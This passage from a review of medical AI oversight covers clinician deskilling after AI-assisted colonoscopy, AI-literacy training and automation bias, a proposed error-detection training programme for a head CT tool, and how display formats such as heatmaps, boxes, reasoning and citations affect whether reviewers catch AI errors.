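The study had no comparison centre without AI, and the four centres began doing more colonoscopies at around the same time as AI was introduced. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The additional patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Endoscopists with fuller lists may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had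 no data on how long they took.

In the second period, detection with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so one might have expected a rate well above 28.4%. A change in the patients would help explain why detection in the second period was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer a more worrying explanation. If AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days will exaggerate its benefit. In their data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection in the months before AI was introduced.

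The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

Finally, detection may have fallen because the doctors paid less attention, even if they kept their skill. To dismiss other causes of change, Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced endoscopists' skills would hardly change by themselves over such a short time. The same argument makes it less likely that three months of part-time AI use erased a skill built up over 27 years. The researchers also suggest that AI users become less motivated and focused when they work without it, and cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. An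 inattentive expert could recover in a day if something restored her attention, whereas one who had lost the skill would need retraining.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, propose a milder reading that they call skill reallocation. On this view, endoscopists leave some of the search for polyps to the AI and spend the attention elsewhere, for example on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That could benefit patients as long as the AI is on. The Polish data can't confirm it, because the researchers did not measure where the attention went. In a reply to the letters, three of the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

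### Later studies have not repeated the decline

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues is the most direct later test. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
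| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's increase while using the AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after using the AI. Three of the six experienced endoscopists had a lower rate at the end, and three had a higher one.

The Polish and Norwegian results contradict each other less than they seem to. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, but it would be of little help to a hospital that intends to keep using AI.

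The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI mainly helps people find small polyps, but the trial excluded those under 5 millimetres, so a decline confined to them would not have shown up. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, ordinary learning over many months could have masked a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

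Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the analysis compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived continued to improve, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. People can improve for many reasons over three years, so AI may still have harmed their unaided work, but any harm was too small to stop the better endoscopists from improving.

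Henry and East disputed the comparison in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They noted that endoscopists had found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI may distract people with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, which is too large for AI to make much difference, so the team thought the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. That defence is reasonable, but it weakens the study as evidence on deskilling, because unmeasured differences between patients could also have affected the adenoma rates.

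### Skills people never learn

Deskilling means losing an ability, but a trainee who has always read head CTs with the AI tool's marks on them may never have learned to read them unaided. A before-and-after study can't detect this, because she has never worked without the tool. Researchers would have to compare her unaided readings with those of trainees who learned without it. An editorial summarised in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's deficiencies until someone takes it away, and questioned whether trainees should have it.

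Pedersen and colleagues recommend the opposite, giving AI to trainees and early-career endoscopists first because they gain most from it. Their results can't settle the matter, because even the inexperienced participants had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and so had learned the basics unaided. *Reply to Henry and East* cites some evidence in favour of AI in training, a retrospective study in which Orzeszko and colleagues reported that using AI in initial endoscopy training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

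A trainee can also learn the tool's mistakes. If it regularly marks calcium in a certain part of the brain as a bleed and nobody corrects it, she may come to believe that bleeds look like that, and keep reporting the calcium as a bleed when the tool is off. In the invented-disease experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians formed a false belief about a drug in much the same way, although every patient they judged carried an AI label. Such a trainee needs cases with confirmed diagnoses, because she would repeat the error in further unaided practice. A department could detect the problem by checking whether her unaided errors cluster in the same kinds of scan as the tool's.

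### Keeping the skill

The usual proposal is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter in the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-free sessions and structured competency assessments for trainees. Neither group tested its proposals, and *Augmentation or erosion?* also presents audits of unaided competence as an idea that still needs a trial.

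The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence on whether regular unaided work preserves skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies (47%) were done without it. If the decline was real and the AI caused it, doing almost half of the work unaided did not prevent it. In the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had no AI, the better endoscopists kept improving. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so a hospital can't tell from them whether one day a week is enough. How people use that time may matter more than how much of it they have, because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out and so has little feedback to learn from.

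Periodic testing is difficult in practice because ordinary results are too noisy to show a decline in one person. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies from the same endoscopist before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. Testing with recorded cases that have known answers is much more efficient, because most of the cases can contain something to find and everyone can take the same test. Recorded cases suit radiology better than colonoscopy, because part of the skill in colonoscopy is moving the camera.

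If the AI is good, unaided work on real patients also means missing some adenomas that it would have helped to find. How many is uncertain, because many observational studies have not found the benefit that randomised trials report. A radiologist can avoid the problem by reading the scan and recording her answer before she opens the tool's output, so that she practises on every case and the patient still benefits from the AI. An endoscopist can't easily do this, because the AI's marks appear while she is looking.

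## What can training achieve?

Lawmakers who require AI literacy expect people who understand AI to oversee it better. But even after 20 hours of AI training, physicians in a trial in Pakistan who received wrong advice from an AI did markedly worse than colleagues who received sound advice.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had all completed a course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written cases. They could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, but were free to ignore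 it and use conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The confidence intervals below come from the preprint.

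| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14.0-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Since the rest didn't see its advice, the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

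Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or 30. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise it as well and compare four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the training would have prevented a loss of 11 points. Such a trial would have to be larger. If Qazi's team had added 44 untrained physicians whose scores varied as much, their estimate of the benefit would have had a margin of error of about eight points either way, so they would probably have missed a benefit of five points.

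The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with the flawed advice did better or worse than they would have done alone. The 14 points are a loss relative to physicians who had ChatGPT's unaltered advice, although the summary of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians".

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

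Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. If they are right, the physicians in Qazi's trial might have lost as many points after hearing the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague. The trial would then show that bad advice does harm, but not that physicians are biased towards machines.

A third group could settle this by receiving the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human specialist. A larger drop in accuracy under ChatGPT's name would be evidence of automation bias, while an equal drop would support the objection. In a 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, accuracy was similar whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. That favours the objection, although none of the advice came from a language model.

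What a course should teach depends partly on whether physicians respond differently to wrong advice from an AI than to wrong advice from a person. If they don't, they need practice in testing any second opinion against the patient's findings, and lessons on how language models work will do little to protect them. The hospital has a problem in either case, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis when the physician follows wrong advice.

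### Courses and higher scores

In a separate trial, Qazi's group tested the effect of access to GPT-4o among physicians who had all received AI-literacy training. For *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the group trained 60 licensed physicians and then randomly gave some of them GPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The summary of Qazi's talk credits this gain to the training, but the difference does not measure the training's effect because both groups received it.

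An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, makes the case for training look stronger. They gave complex written cases to 50 physicians who had no special training in using GPT-4, and access to the model made almost no difference to their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Trained physicians in Lahore closed about 70% of the gap between the score of physicians working without AI and the AI's own score, compared with about an eighth in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

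Training might explain that contrast, but so might other differences between the trials. The Lahore physicians scored far lower without AI, which left them more to gain, and the two teams used different models. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that Goh and colleagues did not test whether poor prompting held their physicians back. Physicians can also score highly by simply following a good model, so a high score with one is weak evidence of good oversight.

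LUMS reports that Lahore physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and features of the patient's context. A course could use such cases to show clinicians where their own judgement is most likely to be needed.

Scores rose by a similar amount after a much shorter course. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute recorded course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. The researchers used two sets of questions and swapped them between groups, so familiarity with the questions doesn't explain the rise. However, participants could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and they might have improved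 just as much with GPT-4 alone, without the course.

Qunaibi and colleagues think the AI alone is unlikely to explain the gain, partly because Goh and colleagues found so little benefit from unguided access. But they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. Their participants were also unusually motivated, since only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the course and both tests. After the course, the share who believed that a well-used AI was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. That belief may be accurate, but it also makes checking seem unnecessary. The test contained no planted errors to show whether participants had become less careful.

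After an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, consulting a chatbot made some medical students' diagnoses more accurate and others' less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst before using the AI improved most.

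Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could therefore tell that it had affected them, but apparently not whether it had helped. All the students had the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether more than 26 would have got worse without it. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion, in which a student could learn that she had given up the right answer because of the chatbot.

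Other evaluations relied on self-reports and did not measure whether participants caught more errors. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for trainee internists in 2025. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% of those surveyed beforehand to 79.5% of those surveyed afterwards, and concern about inaccurate predictions also rose. *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China* found that specialists who had received AI training rated their own AI literacy higher. It called for studies that test skills objectively. In Choudhury's experiment, nurses and physicians accepted much advice that they said they distrusted, so self-reports may not predict how clinicians act.

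### General knowledge and knowledge of one tool

These courses mostly taught clinicians about AI in general. A radiologist can know that AI makes confident mistakes without knowing that her head CT tool confuses calcium with blood. Even if she knows this, she can miss the error on a busy night if she has never practised telling the two apart with the tool's mark on the screen. AI literacy, knowledge of a particular tool's failure patterns and skill in detecting its errors therefore need to be taught and tested separately.

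Published competency frameworks are strongest on AI literacy. Qunaibi and colleagues designed their course to cover a 2022 list of competencies for primary care by Liaw and colleagues. The list includes basic knowledge of AI, critical appraisal, deciding when to use a tool, operating it, talking to patients about it and awareness of its unintended effects. In England, a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England divides staff by role, because a manager who buys a tool needs different knowledge from a clinician who uses it. It recommends product-specific training on top of general education. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health sets out ethical principles rather than clinical skills. None of these documents sets a pass mark for catching a tool's errors, so a hospital could cover every item and still not know whether its reviewers can catch errors well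 enough.

People don't reliably work out a tool's weaknesses for themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) mentions an earlier experiment by the same researchers, who asked participants to describe the kinds of cases where an AI did much worse or much better than people. The researchers had constructed the AI for the experiment, so they knew the right answers. Only half the participants described these cases accurately. The researchers later developed a method that generates the descriptions automatically, so that trainers can give them to new users. A radiology department should likewise tell people where the tool fails instead of hoping that they will notice.

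### Practice with a tool that fails

The best evidence on practising error detection comes from a series of experiments in Berlin, in which engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against readings from the system.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports a 2008 experiment in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students to use a diagnostic aid. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students also experienced failures during training, when the aid missed two of ten faults and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. In the main session, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% failed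 to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had also experienced failures in training.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well, so the warned students had learned much the same lesson from one real failure. But the practice did not carry over to errors of commission. When the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but were no more watchful for missing alarms. If radiologists learn in the same way, practice with false marks will not prepare them for the bleeds a tool fails to mark.

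*Misuse of automation* reports a larger experiment that tested whether experiencing one early wrong diagnosis from an aid protects people against following a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey randomly assigned 88 engineering students to groups that did or did not experience a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All had received the instruction to cross-check. When the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier one followed it (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final error made no significant difference.

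These results appear to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded in the same year that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both can be right if training reduces the errors without eliminating them. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it, and most of those five seemed to have looked at them without taking them in. A rule requiring reviewers to check everything would not have helped these students.

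It is unclear how well the Berlin results apply to medicine. The students had learned to diagnose every possible fault by hand and could tell from the readings whether the aid was right. If a repair was wrong, an alarm stayed red. Radiologists, by contrast, often work with ambiguous evidence and may never learn the outcome. Immediate feedback helped the clinicians in the experiments by Vinas and by Choudhury less, and it did not teach them how to recognise the next error.

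Feedback during ordinary work can change clinicians' habits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who used AI Consult, a tool that alerts them to possible mistakes during a patient's visit. Over time, they made fewer common mistakes even before an alert appeared. The clinicians who left the most serious alerts unresolved lost some of this improvement towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspected that they had become disengaged. These results concern clinicians' own errors, as identified by the AI. A programme that teaches people to catch the AI's errors would need a source of right answers other than the AI.

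### A training programme for the head CT tool

Suppose a hospital tests its head CT tool and finds that it often marks calcium deep in the brain as blood and misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull. Training would begin with examples of both errors and an explanation of how to recognise them. For instance, a bright spot that looks the same on a scan from three years ago is unlikely to be a fresh bleed.

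The radiologist would then read old scans whose diagnoses have been confirmed, with the tool's output on the screen. Some outputs would be wrong, and these would include both kinds of error, preferably ones the tool really made, since invented errors may be too easy to spot. After each scan, she would learn the diagnosis and, if the tool was wrong, which feature of the scan or the patient's history she could have used to detect the error. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes similar simulations for clinicians who treat sepsis, using deliberately wrong advice, but does not test them.

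For the final test, the radiologist might read 60 new scans. The tool would be right on 40, mark calcium as blood on ten and miss a bleed on ten. To pass, she would have to catch at least 16 of the 20 errors and override no more than 4 of the 40 correct outputs. Both limits are necessary, because she could meet the first by rejecting every output and the second by accepting every output. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) used a balanced set for a similar purpose. They asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong, so a student who accepted or rejected every answer would have scored five out of ten.

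A test of this size would sort people only roughly. A radiologist who in the long run catches 90% of such errors would score at least 16 out of 20 about 96% of the time, but one who catches only 70% would do so about 24% of the time. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 32, the weaker radiologist's chance of passing would fall to about 11%. The hospital should also score the two kinds of error separately, because someone could pass by catching all ten false marks while missing four of the ten bleeds.

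The limit on needless overrides is more lenient than it looks. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of scans in daily use, and a radiologist who barely passed the test performs the same way at work. In 1,000 scans, she would catch 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly override 99 of the 990 correct outputs, or about 12 needless overrides for each error caught. She might become less suspicious when errors are rare, but she might then catch fewer of them. A stricter limit would require a test with many more correct outputs, because a radiologist who wrongly overrides none of 40 correct outputs could still have a true rate of around 7%. The hospital could partly compensate by sending disagreements with the tool to a second radiologist before anyone changes the report.

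After a software update, the hospital would run the new version on its collection of old scans and compare its errors with those of the old version. If the update fixed the calcium problem but the tool now flagged a common imaging artefact as blood, reviewers would be looking for the wrong error. They would need new examples and a short retest on the new one. If the errors had not changed, a notice about the update might be enough.

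The evidence for the different parts of this programme varies a good deal:

| Part of the programme | Basis |
|---|---|
| Explaining where the tool fails | Indirect evidence: half the participants in one experiment could not describe an AI's strengths and weaknesses accurately |
| Practice with wrong outputs | Randomised experiments with engineering students |
| Practice with both false marks and missed bleeds | The same line of research, with small groups |
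| Immediate feedback with an explanation | Mixed evidence on feedback, and the explanation is a reasoned proposal |
| A pass mark for both missed errors and needless overrides | Reasoned proposal |
| Retesting after updates | Reasoned proposal |

The experiments with engineering students also don't show how long the benefit lasts, because they ended within hours. A hospital would have to guess when to hold the first refresher, then adjust the timing according to how much people had forgotten.

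A hospital could evaluate the whole programme as it introduced it. Qunaibi and colleagues rejected an untrained control group partly because physicians would have little reason to complete the tests without the course. A waiting list avoids that problem because everyone still gets the training. The hospital would draw lots to decide which half of its radiologists trained in January and which in March, then test everyone on the same scans in February, with those still waiting as the control group.

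## Which ways of presenting AI output help a reviewer catch errors?

A change to the display can help a reviewer tell correct advice from wrong advice, or it can just make her more or less willing to accept any advice. Suppose a radiologist accepts 90% of her head CT tool's correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. If a new display lowers her acceptance of wrong outputs to 30% and doesn't affect her acceptance of correct ones, she has become better at telling them apart. If it lowers her acceptance of correct outputs to 70% as well, she has only become more suspicious. In that second case, with a tool that is wrong on 1% of scans, she would catch two more errors in 1,000 scans but reject 198 more correct outputs.

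To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report results for right and wrong advice separately. Several recent trials mainly report an average over both.

### Should the reviewer answer before seeing the AI?

A radiologist who sees an AI tool's "probable bleed" before looking at the scan may anchor on it. If she records her own reading first, she will notice if the tool's reading conflicts with hers. Recording a reading first is a common form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think a case through for themselves. As with the dermatologists' slider, people may then ignore the AI's corrections.

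*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy US physicians, nearly all internists, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could see the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources such as Google, pasted their answers into the system, read the AI's opinion and could then revise. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and the AI disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

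Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who made their own assessment first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient's care, and this difference was statistically significant.

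That result favours showing the AI's opinion first, but it is little evidence that doing so helps physicians catch errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Harm was directly recorded only in the group that answered first. After these physicians consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of all their cases). The AI may have misled the other group just as often, but nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone.

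Everett and colleagues also found that the AI sometimes anchored on the physician's answers, even though its instructions were to disregard them. They examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer without the physician's text and hiding that answer until the physician has recorded her own. The head CT tool doesn't have this problem, because it analyses only the scan.

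AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations with an AI tool that suggested a category for each. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The radiologists followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw the suggestion first, and changed a correct reading to the wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they read the mammogram first.

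These counts don't measure quite the same thing, since some radiologists who saw the AI first might have chosen the wrong category anyway. But answering first seems to have given these readers little protection against the AI's errors. The physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Cognitive forcing also failed in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues.

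One explanation is that a reviewer who records her own answer can see when she and the AI disagree, but gets no new evidence about which of them is right. Hospitals still have good reasons to ask radiologists to record their answers, because doing so keeps their skills in practice and lets the hospital measure how they respond to the tool. But hospitals shouldn't count on it to catch more errors.

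### Boxes and heatmaps

An explanation could supply the missing evidence. If the head CT tool draws a box around a bright spot, the radiologist knows where to look and can judge whether the spot is blood or calcium. But directing her attention to the spot may also make the tool's conclusion more convincing.

An early study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested marks on chest X-rays only with accurate advice, so it could not show whether the marks help anyone notice an error. In a 2024 experiment that included wrong advice, Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas behind the AI's diagnosis. Others saw global explanations,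 which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) gives the physicians' accuracy:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local (a box on the image) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (a typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice was correct, but they did not help physicians catch its mistakes. When the advice was wrong, physicians did badly with either type. Their accuracy was 2.5 points lower with boxes, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would be right to choose boxes, because even if the 2.5-point difference were real, the AI would have to be wrong more than three-quarters of the time before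 boxes did worse overall.

The Milan experiment had a much more encouraging result with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Radiologists read the mammograms alone, then with the AI's categories, and then with both the categories and a heatmap. When they saw the AI's category before making their own reading, they followed a wrong category in 32 of 180 cases (17.8%) with heatmaps, down from 65 with the categories alone. Among the least experienced readers, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. When they saw the category after making their own reading, they gave up 31 correct readings, down from 61. On the cases the researchers had left unaltered, they were right 90.1% of the time with heatmaps and 86.2% unaided, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

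The two experiments made different comparisons, which could explain their results. Everyone in the 2024 study saw some kind of explanation, so it could compare boxes with typical examples but could not show whether either was better than no explanation. The Milan study compared showing heatmaps with showing no explanation. Heatmaps could therefore halve errors relative to showing the AI's category alone, even if boxes were no better than typical examples.

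The planted errors also differed. In the 2024 study, a wrong diagnosis came with a box or an example chosen to match it, so the explanation supported the error. The Milan researchers changed the category a working AI had produced. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would still have reflected the AI's original reading. A radiologist might then have seen a suspicious category beside a heatmap with little highlighted, and the mismatch would have alerted her to a problem. An AI that misreads a mammogram on its own would produce a heatmap that matches its mistake, so the radiologist would not get this warning about a real error.

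Simpler problems also cast doubt on the size of the Milan effect. Readers always saw the heatmaps last, after viewing every mammogram twice. Although the sessions were at least a month apart, readers may have remembered difficult cases or learned that the tool was often slightly off. Heatmaps reduced the odds of following a wrong category by 44% after statistical adjustment, compared with 62% when calculated from the raw counts. The least experienced group had two people, and their improvement was 13 fewer errors in 60 cases. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers advise caution about the results by experience level.

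Marks on an image also help with only some kinds of error. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that classifies how far a cancer has spread, radiologists could use image marks to check individual growths but not the logic that turned those growths into a stage. A tool can't mark a bleed it has missed. In the breast screening experiment in which readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes also settled on those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

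### Step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 output with 101 US radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of the three formats, and left GPT-4's errors in the output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and wrote the diagnosis in their own words.

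| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. One patient had many growths in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step version linked each finding to melanoma that had spread from the eye, so a radiologist could check each finding against the images and judge whether it fitted that diagnosis.

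Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better answers. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a short answer. Radiologists who copied it every time would have scored 5 percentage points higher with the reasoning. The actual difference between those two groups was 7.2 points. The list was wrong even more often, which could explain why it helped so little. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, researchers would need to show the same answers with and without it.

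Some more direct evidence comes from *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which reports that listing a diagnosis with four alternatives increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. This is surprising because doctors routinely use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Perhaps seeing the rejected alternatives makes a wrong diagnosis look more carefully considered.

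### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations should make text easier to check, because the reviewer can compare a claim with its source. Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use them. Their tool, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model answers from those passages and cites them. Physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave a first answer, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own.

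Physicians were more accurate with the tool overall, but Chanda and colleagues found that they responded to it very differently depending on how they had rated its sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

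Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few decisions. If physicians had kept their right answer in four more of the 23, the share kept would have been 52% instead of 34.8%.

These figures also do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not randomise how well the sources supported the answers. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive might have rated its sources generously and might have switched even without them. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might also have been more likely both to see support in the sources and to change their answer. A randomised experiment would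 have to pair right and wrong answers with good sources, irrelevant sources and no sources.

In decisions where only the physician or only the AI was right at first, the AI was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when the physician thought its sources supported its answer, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when she didn't. It was therefore reasonable to take the AI more seriously when its sources looked good. But physicians who saw support were more likely to accept the AI's errors as well as its corrections. They gave up a correct first answer almost as often (65%) as an incorrect one (77%). Without perceived support, the rates were 8% and 34%.

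A source can be about the right disease without settling the question. For example, a passage on rosacea may describe the patient's symptoms accurately but not identify which form she has. Chanda and colleagues suggest displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and that warn when the search found little. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. However, their participants had already rated every source before they could revise, so the check would have to be more specific than rating whether the source is supportive. It could require physicians to point to the sentence that rules out their own answer.

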